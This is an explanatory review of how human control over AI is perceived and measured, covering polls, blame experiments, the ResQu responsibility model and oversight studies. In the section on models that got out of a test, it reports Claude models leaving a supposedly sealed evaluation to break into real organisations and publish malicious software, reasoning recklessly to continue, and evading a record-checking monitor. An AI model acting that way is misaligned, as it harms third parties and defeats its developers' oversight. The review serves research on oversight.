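When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on the responsibility assigned to any party or on fear of losing control. For the articles about language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility but was inconclusive for the user's responsibility, the AI's responsibility and fear of losing control. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that humanlike descriptions of chatbots make people somewhat more afraid of losing control. It also can't show how seeing such language every day for years affects people.

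This broadly agrees with Petersen and Almor's finding that wording made almost no difference, on average, to how much responsibility students assigned to an AI. Joo found a larger effect on blame, but he changed the facts participants were given about the AI, telling them it had a dog and a favourite film. Hou and colleagues tried to change only the wording.

Another 97 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. They also had less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence favoured little or no change in how they ranked users (Bayes factor 4.8) and developers (3.3) for responsibility. The results for the AI's responsibility and for loss of control were inconclusive.

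Surprisingly, articles about AI catastrophes did not clearly increase fear of losing control. Perhaps many participants were already afraid, or 97 people were too few to detect an increase. The researchers also used different cases and statements before and after the reading, and gave them to everyone in the same order. If the later statements about control were harder to agree with, they could have hidden a real increase in fear. A comparison group that answered the same questions after reading something unrelated would have shown whether this happened.

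### Fear in general and blame in particular

Expecting humans to lose control of AI may seem inconsistent with holding humans responsible when AI causes harm. But the majority worry more about humans misusing AI than about autonomous AI, which fits with their tendency to blame humans. This explains only part of the apparent inconsistency, because the Yahoo/YouGov and CBS results suggest that many people also take loss of control seriously.

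Timing could explain more of the difference. Yahoo/YouGov asked what AI will become and Quinnipiac asked about future systems, while most blame experiments involve machines that exist or seem close to existing. People might think of today's chatbot as a database that its owner controls, and of future AI as something that nobody controls. The Searchlight and Bryson Gillette results are consistent with this, but they come from different people, and neither survey included a direct question about whether humans control today's systems.

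Timing can't explain everything either, because people still blame humans in stories where control has already failed. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, an AI decided on its own to hack a bank, and participants blamed the careless developer more than the AI. People who reason this way can consistently fear that humans will lose control of AI and blame those whose carelessness lets it happen.

People may also hold someone more responsible without thinking that person had more control, as Zhai and colleagues found with the occupants of driverless cars. If this is common, beliefs about whether humanity will control AI may have little to do with whom people blame for a particular crash.

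Polls cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the polls differ from the blame experiments in several ways. The poll questions about loss of control are about the future and humanity as a whole, while the experiments are usually about a named user or company and a single accident. Researchers could separate the effects of time and scale by asking people whether a particular hospital controls its current triage tool, whether it will control the tool's successor in ten years, and whether hospitals in general will control theirs.

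It is also possible that the people who fear losing control and the people who blame humans are mostly different people. Separate polls and experiments can't show this, but Hou and colleagues asked the same participants about both and published their individual answers. Anyone could use those data to check whether participants who expected humans to lose control ranked the AI as more responsible and the developer as less responsible. A strong link would suggest that the apparent contradiction comes partly from combining the opinions of different groups. If there were no link, many individuals would hold both views, but it would still be unclear why, because the statements about control were about AI in general and the cases of harm were about particular systems.

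## How can human control over an AI system be measured?

Polls and vignette experiments measure how much control people think humans have over AI systems. To check whether people are right, researchers have to measure the control itself, and no single number covers all of it. They have an exact measure of the influence humans actually exercise and several measures of perceived control, but their tests of humans' ability to intervene are less developed.

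### The ResQu model

Human influence can be measured with the model that Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, introduced in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The model is meant to calculate how much of what a human and a machine do together comes from the human alone, which they call the human's causal responsibility.

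The model uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero, because the result is certain. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since someone who always guesses heads will usually be right. The entropy H of an outcome is the sum of p × log₂ p over all possible results, with the sign reversed, where p is the probability of each result.

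Now suppose an AI system recommends approving or refusing each loan application, and a bank employee makes the final decision. Let Z be the final decision and Y everything the system sensed, inferred and chose. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who knows nothing about the case. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything about the system's part in it. That remaining uncertainty must come from the employee, so her share is:

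Responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

If she always follows the recommendation, anyone who knows it can predict her decision, so H(Z|Y) and her score are both 0. If her decisions have no statistical connection with anything the system did, knowing Y doesn't help to predict them, and she scores 1. An employee who ignores the recommendation but reads the same file as the system will score less than 1, because her decisions will often match the system's. The model measures what the human adds, so reaching the system's conclusion independently doesn't raise her score.

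### A worked example

Suppose the system recommends approval and refusal equally often, and the employee reverses a random 10% of its recommendations. Her decisions still divide evenly between approval and refusal, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation will predict her decision correctly 90% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty is the same as for the biased coin:

H(Z|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

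Her score is therefore 0.47. Other rates of reversal give these scores:

| Share of recommendations reversed at random | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0 |

The score measures how unpredictable the employee's decisions are given the system's recommendations, which is different from the share she reverses. If she reverses one recommendation in ten, she scores almost half of the maximum because nobody can tell from the system's behaviour which cases she will reverse. If she reverses every recommendation, she scores 0 because her decisions are perfectly predictable again, even though each applicant gets the opposite of what the system recommended.

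The score also depends on how varied the recommendations are, so two employees who behave identically can get different scores. If the system approves 90% of applications and the employee still reverses a random 10%, H(Z) falls to 0.68 bits while H(Z|Y) stays at 0.47, so her score rises to 0.69.

### Full authority and little influence

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that finds and classifies targets but leaves the decision to fire to a human operator. The operator can override every classification and so has complete formal authority. Douer and Meyer assumed that the operator knew how reliable the system was and made the best possible use of its classification and the operator's own observations.

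The operator's influence then depended mainly on who was better at telling targets from other objects. The operator scored below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good, and close to zero when it was more than three times as good. When the two were equally good, the operator scored 40 to 60% if both were accurate and 60 to 80% if both were inaccurate.

The operator's values also affected the score. An operator much more worried than the machine's designers about hitting civilians would rely less on its classifications, even if it was the better judge of targets. With a machine three times as good as the operator, the score rose from under 10% to between 40 and 50% when the operator's and machine's thresholds for firing differed more than tenfold.

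Douer and Meyer conclude that just requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. Their conclusion is convincing about human influence, but a low score for influence isn't necessarily a fault. If the machine really is three times as good at recognising targets and has the right priorities, an operator who overrides it more often will make more mistakes.

The model also gives the same score to a human *in* the loop, who must approve each shot, and a human *on* the loop, who can veto it. Both make the same decision from the same information, and the scores match only because the model leaves out time. If the operator looks away for ten seconds, a weapon that needs approval won't fire, but one that fires unless someone objects will.

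### What the score misses

The score is an average over many cases and assumes that the human and the machine behave consistently. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) developed a different model for decisions that unfold over time. They found that a person's influence can be sensitive to changes in their ability to detect problems, for example when they get tired, which they call a "Responsibility Cliff".

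The formula also counts random reversals as influence. An employee who reverses 10% of recommendations by rolling a ten-sided die can get the same score as a colleague who reverses 10% because she has found mistakes. The model leaves out designers, so the formula counts the results of their choices, such as how the triage tool weighs symptoms, as part of the machine's contribution.

For questions of blame, the most important limit of the ResQu model is that it measures how much influence a person exercised, not whether they could have intervened. One nurse might have ten minutes per patient and a full chart, check every ranking and rightly find nothing to correct. Another might have three seconds per patient and approve everything because she can't do otherwise. Both would score 0, although only the first was able to intervene.

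*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes an account on which an overseer is effective only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the hospital, the nurse would need the power to change what happens to the patient, know enough to recognise a bad ranking, be alert enough to act on her judgment, and want to do the job properly. The first nurse may meet all four requirements, while the second lacks at least epistemic access. An obvious way to tell them apart is to plant errors in the rankings and see who catches them.

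### Judging a single past event

Courts and employers usually have to judge a single event rather than an average. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion because of one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, given that such systems also produce many false alarms.

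They can't calculate entropy from a single event, because it reveals only one decision and not how often the person would have decided otherwise. They offer two other measures for cases in which a human made the final choice. One is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probability that the warning is correct: one based only on the system's output, one based only on what the person observed, and one that combines both correctly. If D is the distance between two estimates, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), then:

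Human share = D(combined, system only) / [D(combined, system only) + D(combined, human only)]

If the combined estimate is the same as the system's, the person added nothing and the share is 0.

The other measure is how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew at the time. It compares the action's expected value with that of the best available action. The best action scores 1, and much worse actions score close to 0.

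In Douer and Meyer's example, an alarm signals a problem, but the person sees strong evidence that nothing is wrong and overrides it. The probability of a problem would be 72% based on the alarm alone and 1% based on the person's evidence alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the person's estimate, so the human share is 79%. Overriding the alarm has an expected value of 7.6 points, against −8.4 for accepting it, so it scores 1 for reasonableness. The problem turns out to be real and the person loses 20 points, but this doesn't change the score, because about 8% of correct decisions like this one will end badly.

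The same method gives a share of 0 for the nurse who sees only a name and a colour code. This is sensible because she has no information of her own, so the combined estimate is the tool's estimate. If the tool is usually right, approving its ranking is also the most reasonable thing she can do.

A technical weakness of the reasonableness score is that it depends on the units in which investigators express costs and benefits. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the second-best action scores 78%. If investigators restated the same payoffs in a unit one-tenth the size, every figure would be ten times larger and the same action would score about 9%. Investigators would also have to know what the person saw and how reliable the system was, and these facts are often disputed after an accident.

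### Testing meaningful human control

Someone can influence a system a great deal without meeting the standard of meaningful human control, which requires the system to respond to relevant moral reasons (tracking) and at least one person to understand it properly (tracing). Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translated these requirements into four properties that engineers can work with:

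- The designers have defined the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within them.
- The humans and the system have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities and limits.
- The relevant humans have both the ability and the authority to control the system.
- Investigators can link the system's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible for them.

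They argue that a person should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Their example is a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but only approves an AI system's recommendations. The hurried nurse has a similar problem, although she never had the chance to do the job better.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, looked for behaviour and questionnaire items that could stand for these properties. They had 24 people overtake slower traffic in a driving simulator while the car partly steered itself. In one version, the driver and the car steered together. In the other, the driver took over completely by applying force to the wheel. In every automated trial the car failed without warning and headed for a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash. After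 each trial, drivers rated several statements from 1 to 10. The researchers had predicted which behaviour would go with higher ratings:

| Property | What drivers rated | Behaviour expected with a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible representations | The car understood my intentions | Less conflict between the driver's and the car's steering; fewer takeovers |
| Compatible representations | I understood the car's behaviour | Less steering conflict; fewer back-and-forth corrections |
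| Compatible representations | We were working towards the same goal | Less steering conflict; less force; fewer corrections and takeovers |
| Ability and authority | I had sufficient control | Faster reactions; less force; fewer corrections; smoother driving; more time to spare before a collision |
| Link to a responsible human | I felt responsible | More takeovers; greater departure from the car's planned path |

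They didn't test the property about permitted situations, because it was the same for both versions of the car.

George and colleagues confirmed only one of the 15 predicted links: drivers felt better understood when there was less steering conflict. Drivers also reported more control in trials where they reacted later, the opposite of what was predicted. A study of 24 people can easily miss weaker links, and the researchers present their results as preliminary evidence for the method. Still, researchers can't yet infer how much control a driver feels from these kinds of behaviour, or infer the behaviour from the feeling.

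Even the confirmed link is more about perception than control. The car followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to anyone's intentions, so drivers felt understood when its steering happened to match theirs. Drivers also can't know whether the manufacturer's engineers understood the system, so their ratings can't show whether the system meets the tracing requirement.

The planted failure is more promising as a test of capacity because it shows, without relying on the driver's own account, whether a driver with a given amount of time and information can prevent a crash.

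### Asking people how much control they feel

Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects the *sense of agency*. They distinguish an immediate feeling of having done something from a later, considered judgment of having caused it.

Researchers usually measure this judgment by asking people. Zhai and colleagues used a single statement about whether the occupant controlled the driving. Other researchers use longer questionnaires about a person's own control. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, used six items, and *The Role of Variability in Human-Machine Interaction Experience* (2026) used 13 items about control over movements and their outcomes. Some of the 13 items say that the person has control and others say that they lack it, which helps identify people who agree with every statement.

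People's answers depend on exactly what researchers ask. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) had eight colleagues try an AI tool for making images, stories and videos. The participants rated its effect on four feelings from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The averages were 4.1 for agency, 3.9 for control, 3.2 for ownership of the work and 2.8 for authorship. The sample is too small to establish what is typical, but these participants evidently distinguished between the four feelings.

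Ratings have other weaknesses. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that people may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and that asking about agency may alter the experience itself. A rating also can't show whether the person is right. Douer and Meyer (2019) therefore collected participants' ratings in their laboratory experiments alongside the ResQu model's predictions and a measure of participants' actual influence (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*).

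### Intentional binding

Another method infers people's sense of control from how they perceive time, without asking them about control. When people cause something deliberately, they tend to perceive their action and its effect as closer together in time than they were, an illusion known as *intentional binding*. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the classic procedure, in which participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In some trials, they report where the hand was when they pressed a key that did nothing, or when they heard a tone they hadn't caused. In others, the key press produces the tone. If participants place the press later and the tone earlier in these trials, the experimenter takes the shift as a sign that they felt in control. In a quicker version, participants estimate the delay between two events.

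*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used the quicker version alongside a rating scale. In the second experiment, participants played a game in which a computer moved a character left or right to win or lose points. Sometimes they chose the direction with an arrow key, and sometimes they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Either way, the computer announced the direction aloud before the character moved. The researchers analysed data from 47 people.

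Participants underestimated the delay between their key press and the announcement by about 42 milliseconds, which indicates binding. They showed no binding between the announcement and the movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction. But when asked whether they had caused the movement, participants mostly said yes if they had chosen the direction and no if the computer had.

In this game, the ratings matched people's actual influence over the direction better than binding did. The comparison may be unfair to binding, though, because the second delay began with the computer's announcement rather than an action by the participant.

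Some research also raises a more basic doubt about what binding measures. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, cite studies that found binding when people only watched someone else act. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* describes research suggesting that binding reflects the perception of cause and effect, with or without intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reports that recent experiments found about as much binding without intended actions as with them. If these critics are right, someone could show binding for an event they know they didn't control.

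Some roboticists want to estimate how much control a person feels while the person is using a machine. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) proposes a measure called the disagreement angle, which draws on theories that people feel in control when what happens matches what they intended. The measure could help a robot adjust its assistance, but it captures only one part of the feeling of control, and only indirectly.

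Binding and the disagreement angle cannot measure how much control an observer attributes to someone else, because a person reading about the nurse does not press a key or steer a robot. Researchers who study lay blame therefore have to rely mostly on ratings. If Alicke is right about blame validation, blame itself can distort those ratings.

### General-purpose agents

Most of these measures suit a system with a fixed task, such as ranking patients or steering a car. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure human control over general-purpose agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards whatever goal a user gives them.

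The ResQu formula can give a user a score of 0 for a crime he ordered such an agent to commit. Suppose he tells the agent to hack a bank, as Brown did in one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, and then leaves it alone. Anyone who knows everything the agent inferred and chose also knows what it did, so H(Z|Y) is 0 and so is the user's score. The formula measures what people add to a machine's choices and leaves out the goals they gave it beforehand. It also requires stable probabilities, which are hard to estimate when an agent rarely does the same task twice.

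Tracking is also hard to test, but for a different reason. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can respond perfectly to someone's immediate reasons and still fail to respond to more distant ones. When Brown asked only for quick money, the AI robbed a bank. This served his immediate wish, but presumably not his wish to stay out of prison. A test that compared the result only with his instruction would miss that failure.

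Asking the user for approval helps only if the request comes at the right time and with the right information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a general plan can't catch an error in its details. Asking after the agent has done something irreversible merely notifies the user. The review recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, how much mental effort this takes and whether they can repair the damage. One round of these capacity tests may not be enough, because overseeing agents can itself make people worse at oversight, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats ways of evaluating oversight as part of what makes it effective.

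Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing on losing control of AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. This requires people to keep setting and revising goals, and to have a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and their smaller goals must fit their larger ones.

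On this definition, control comes in degrees and depends on whose goals are at stake. It also differs from control over an AI system. A hospital could keep the power to switch off its triage tool but lose control of triage because its staff had forgotten how to triage patients without the tool. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose this kind of control through AI far less capable than the superhuman systems that pollsters often ask about.

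The definition is too broad to yield a single score, but it suggests a test. The hospital could run a drill with invented patients, have the tool rank some of the sickest too low, and record whether the staff still treat them first.

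## How far does perceived control depart from actual control?

People are fairly good at judging their own influence over a decision shared with a machine when the task is simple and they learn immediately whether they were right. They are less reliable when they judge someone else's influence after a serious mistake, or when there is no sign that something has failed.

Douer and Meyer found the closest match between perceived and actual influence in two laboratory experiments with students at Tel Aviv University. They compared three quantities. *Theoretical* responsibility is the ResQu score a person would get by using an automated aid as well as possible. *Measured* responsibility is the score calculated from what participants did, and *subjective* responsibility is how much participants thought they had contributed.

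### Sorting rectangles

Participants played a quality inspector in a factory. Each product appeared on screen as a rectangle. Defective products were taller on average, but the heights overlapped enough that nobody could be certain which were defective. A red or green square showed whether the automated aid had classified the product as defective. The participant then accepted or rejected the product and immediately saw whether the decision was correct. Participants earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good product, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

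In the first experiment, 60 participants each used a strong aid, which classified 87% of products correctly, and a weak one, which classified 69% correctly. The researchers made the heights overlap more for half of the participants, so that these "weak performers" could do only about as well alone as the weak aid. The other half could do about as well alone as the strong aid. The 30 participants in the second experiment, all weak performers, used the strong aid and a cautious version of it, which almost never missed a defect but wrongly flagged 65% of the good products.

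| Experiment | Participants | Aid | Theoretical | Measured | Subjective (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| First | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| First | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second | Weak | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second | Weak | Strong but cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, measured responsibility correlated at 0.98 with theoretical responsibility and at 0.94 with subjective responsibility. The large exception was weak performers with the strong aid, whose measured responsibility was more than three times the theoretical value because they relied on the aid too little. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and simply following the aid.

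These participants still sensed that they contributed less with the strong aid than with the weak one, and they noticed that the strong aid was better. But they gave their own judgment too much weight, so they were better at sensing how much influence they had than at deciding how much to use.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because they rest on only six averages. A correlation can also be close to 1 when one set of figures is consistently too high. A rating of 2.5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, so the ratings show that participants knew when they were contributing more or less, but not that they knew how much they contributed.

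Participants seem to have based their ratings more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. That worked well here because they could see the aid succeed or fail 100 times. Someone who relies on a product's reputation instead could easily misjudge their own contribution.

### The dairy alarm

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the same model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor there signals that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and reports a tank as empty when it still contains milk. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk. The operator could instead leave the control room for about 15 minutes, climb to the top of the tank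 and look inside.

Each tank runs empty 4.8 times a day on average, so only about one alert in 3,900 is false. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty 90% of the time, which is good but far less reliable than the sensor. Suppose an alert arrives and the operator thinks the tank still contains milk. The probability that it is empty is still 99.78%. The average cost of each choice, in Israeli shekels, is then:

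Checking the tank: 0.9978 × 750 ≈ 748 (production lost if the alert was right)

Flushing the tank: 0.0022 × 5,040 ≈ 11 (milk and detergent lost if the alert was wrong)

The operator should therefore flush the tank even when he doubts the alert. Because he should always follow the sensor, his responsibility score is 0.

Douer and colleagues then asked five employees, one from each of five jobs, to judge an operator in three invented incidents. In the first, he flushed a tank that a shift manager had filled half an hour earlier. In the second, he was tired and flushed a tank that someone had filled some hours earlier, which still contained some milk. In the third, he suspected a false alert and went to check, but the tank was empty. The employees rated his responsibility for the loss from 0 to 100%:

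| Employee's job | Flushed a full tank (10,000 shekels lost) | Flushed a partly full tank (2,000 lost) | Checked an empty tank (750 lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Low | Low | Low |
| Control-room shift supervisor | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Quality assurance manager | Full | Partial | Low |
| Chief financial officer | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Production line worker | Full | Full | Responsible |

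The operator's ratings were closest to the calculated score, but he may not have understood the situation better than the others. He was judging someone who did his own job, so he had a reason to be lenient. The shift supervisor had a reason to be harsh about the first incident, because the supervisor in that story had filled the tank and then left the room. The study had only one respondent per job, so it can't separate these motives from honest differences of opinion, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal.

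A score of 0 also doesn't prove the harsher employees wrong. The calculation covers a typical alert and allows only two responses, flushing the tank or climbing it. The supervisor pointed out that the operator could have called him, which would have taken much less than 15 minutes. A full tank usually lasts about four hours, so one filled half an hour earlier was unlikely to be empty. If the operator could easily have learned this, he had the capacity to prevent the loss, even though the usual best strategy gives him no influence.

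The second incident is better evidence that outsiders expect too much. The alert came at a plausible time and the operator made the best choice according to the calculation, yet four of the five employees still held him at least partly responsible. A fully alert operator should have made the same choice, though this operator's tiredness may have made him seem careless.

### Watching someone else decide

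Observers who see every decision do better than the people who judged the dairy operator, who knew only how one incident had ended. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the rectangle task with 30 pairs of engineering students. One member of each pair, the actor, worked as a weak performer and classified products with one aid and then the other. The observer sat behind the actor and could see the rectangles, the aid's signals, the actor's choices and the results. The two were not allowed to talk, and they filled in the same questionnaire separately.

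The actors again relied too little on the strong aid. Their measured responsibility with it was 49%, when the best strategy would have given 12%. They rated their own contribution at 4.5 out of 7 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. The observers therefore noticed that the actors contributed less with the strong aid, but saw a smaller difference than the actors did.

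Douer and Meyer warn that observers such as managers may give too much weight to the human's contribution. The ratings for the strong aid fit this warning. With the weak aid, however, the observers' average rating was slightly lower than the actors' own, and the two groups did not differ significantly overall. The observers seem to have been less sensitive than the actors to the quality of the aid, rather than generally harsher on the person using it.

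The actors were biased too. They thought they were better at spotting defects than the weak aid, though the researchers had made the two equally good. Observers who saw the weak aid first did not think the actors were better. People who work with a mediocre machine may therefore blame it for errors that are no worse than their own.

The dairy employees disagreed far more than the actors and observers did. One likely reason is that the observers watched 100 decisions with each aid, most of them correct, while the employees read about a single loss. The employees may also have meant something different by "responsible", since they were asked about responsibility for a loss, while the students were asked about contributions to decisions.

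### Late reactions in a driving simulator

In the simulator study by George and colleagues, the 24 drivers reported more control when they reacted later (p = .014). This was contrary to prediction, and several things could explain it.

Feeling in control might have made drivers complacent and therefore slower to react. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers reported more control and reacted faster when they steered together with the car than when they had to take over from it. But their analysis had already adjusted for the difference between these two versions of the car, so complacency could still explain why drivers reacted later in some trials than in others with the same version. The researchers also suggest that drivers who react late have to make a bigger correction than those who react early, and that making a bigger correction may feel more like being in control.

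The pattern may also be a coincidence. George and colleagues tested 15 links. If none of them existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of .014 or lower would still be about 19%.

The drivers were also a small and very similar group, aged 23 to 36 and from Delft University of Technology, where the researchers recruited them through flyers, personal contacts and other participants. They knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated trial, so they were much better prepared than someone whose car has driven safely for months. Their control ratings also covered a whole drive of about 100 seconds, while their reaction time was measured at one moment in it.

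Such a sample can't show that drivers in general feel most in control when they are slowest, but it does give some reason to test whether drivers can intervene rather than rely on their feeling of control. Drivers' perceptions weren't always wrong, though. One driver complained of having too little control because they couldn't change the car's speed, which the researchers had fixed at 50 km/h.

### Controls that people like but rarely use

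In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a "plan mode" for an AI agent that builds and edits spreadsheets. They work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel. In plan mode, the agent asks questions about the task and then writes a plan of up to seven steps. The user can rewrite, delete or reorder the steps, or have the agent carry out only the first few. The agent can't change the spreadsheet until the user tells it to start.

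In February 2026, 24 people each completed one task in plan mode and a similar one in an ordinary mode, where the agent started work immediately. Some made a household budget and a personal schedule, while others used data to choose a holiday and a film. Only 2 of the 24 edited the plan in the interface, and 6 had the agent carry out part of it, but 14 said they liked being able to edit or rearrange the steps, which they saw as a way to control the agent.

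This could be an illusion of control, but a user who reads a plan and likes it has no reason to edit it. Participants also influenced the plans by answering 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 10 participants changed the first plan, mostly by typing a request to the agent.

However, plan mode seems to have changed participants' feeling of control more than the result. They expressed almost the same number of distinct requirements in both modes (6.5 and 6.4 on average), though in the ordinary mode they were more likely to add them after seeing the agent's work. The finished spreadsheets had similar contents, and almost everyone was satisfied with them in both modes.

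Kumar and colleagues did not plant errors in the plans, so it is unclear whether users would have caught a bad one. If users can't recognise a bad plan, they have little ability to correct it, even when they are allowed to edit it. Kumar and colleagues also warn that people who accept most of a plan may end up following the agent's priorities. They demonstrated the editing features before the task, which may have made participants value those features more.

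### Models that got out of a test

People who build AI systems can also be wrong about how much control they have. Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests whether they can carry out cyberattacks. In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Staff run the models without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks to see what they can do. In several of these tests, the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was false.

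According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the test environments left a connection to the internet open, and neither company knew. Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations while trying to complete their tasks. In the most elaborate case, a model published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it.

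The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026, and staff found all three on 24 July. They had started looking only the day before, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Their search of 141,006 test runs missed some runs with internet access. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, they discovered those runs and then a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

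Staff had the authority to stop these tests, and they stopped all their cybersecurity tests on the day they found the first signs of trouble. They also had time, since each run involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. But they lacked information, much like the operators at Three Mile Island who couldn't see the water level. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and usually reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards.

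Nobody measured how much control the staff thought they had. But it seems very unlikely that they would have told models without safeguards to attack a target if they had known the models could reach real ones. Their confidence depended on a belief about the environment that they had not adequately checked.

They also misjudged why the models had attacked. In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked mainly because they believed everything they encountered was part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the most elaborate incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's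 own statements.

Better monitoring could give staff the information they lacked. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. But another new monitor, which checks records afterwards, would have missed the most elaborate incident because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. Developers who rely on such a monitor could again overestimate their control.

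### Why the incidents don't give a rate

In July, Anthropic reported six runs out of the 141,006 it had searched, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how often models escape human control. It doesn't account for how many of the runs had an open connection, and the search missed some that did. All the incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, in which the models were told to attack and had no cyber safeguards, so the conditions differed from those of ordinary use.

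Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. But these records came from many kinds of testing and training, and in much of that work a model may have had no opportunity or reason to attack anyone. Dividing by this larger number would make the risk look tiny without measuring it more accurately.

Developers were also wrong about containment in cases outside the four incidents. Anthropic found several more faulty configurations in its internal tests, which models had used without breaking into outside systems. The incidents show only that experienced developers can be wrong about containment for months. To estimate how often developers overestimate their control, investigators would have to count the environments that staff believed were sealed and test how many actually were.

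### When people can tell how much control they have

Feedback could explain much of the difference between these cases. The students saw the result of every decision. The dairy's control room receives about 3,900 alerts for each false one, and a manager is likely to hear only about the one that ruins the milk. Anthropic's staff had no feedback until they searched the records, because a test with an open connection could look the same to them as a sealed one.

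The Delft results fit this explanation less well. Drivers could see whether they had hit the motorcyclist, but their feeling of control didn't match the speed of their reactions. Perhaps they needed more specific feedback, since a driver can avoid a crash without learning how much time was left.

People may also perceive their influence more easily than their capacity to intervene. They exercise influence in every decision, but often learn whether they can intervene only when something goes wrong. The spreadsheet users knew they could edit a plan but had little chance to learn whether they would recognise a bad one.

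People who judge an accident usually know who had authority over the system and have seen one failure, but they know little about the decisions that came before it. A hospital board investigating the triage patient's death would have the same problem as the dairy's managers, unless it also examined the rankings that the nurse had been right to approve.

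## How does perceived control affect trust?

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust it slightly, and they can feel happier when given controls that do nothing. There is less evidence that a feeling of control makes people trust an AI system itself, and very little on how it affects their trust in the person supervising the system or the company behind it.

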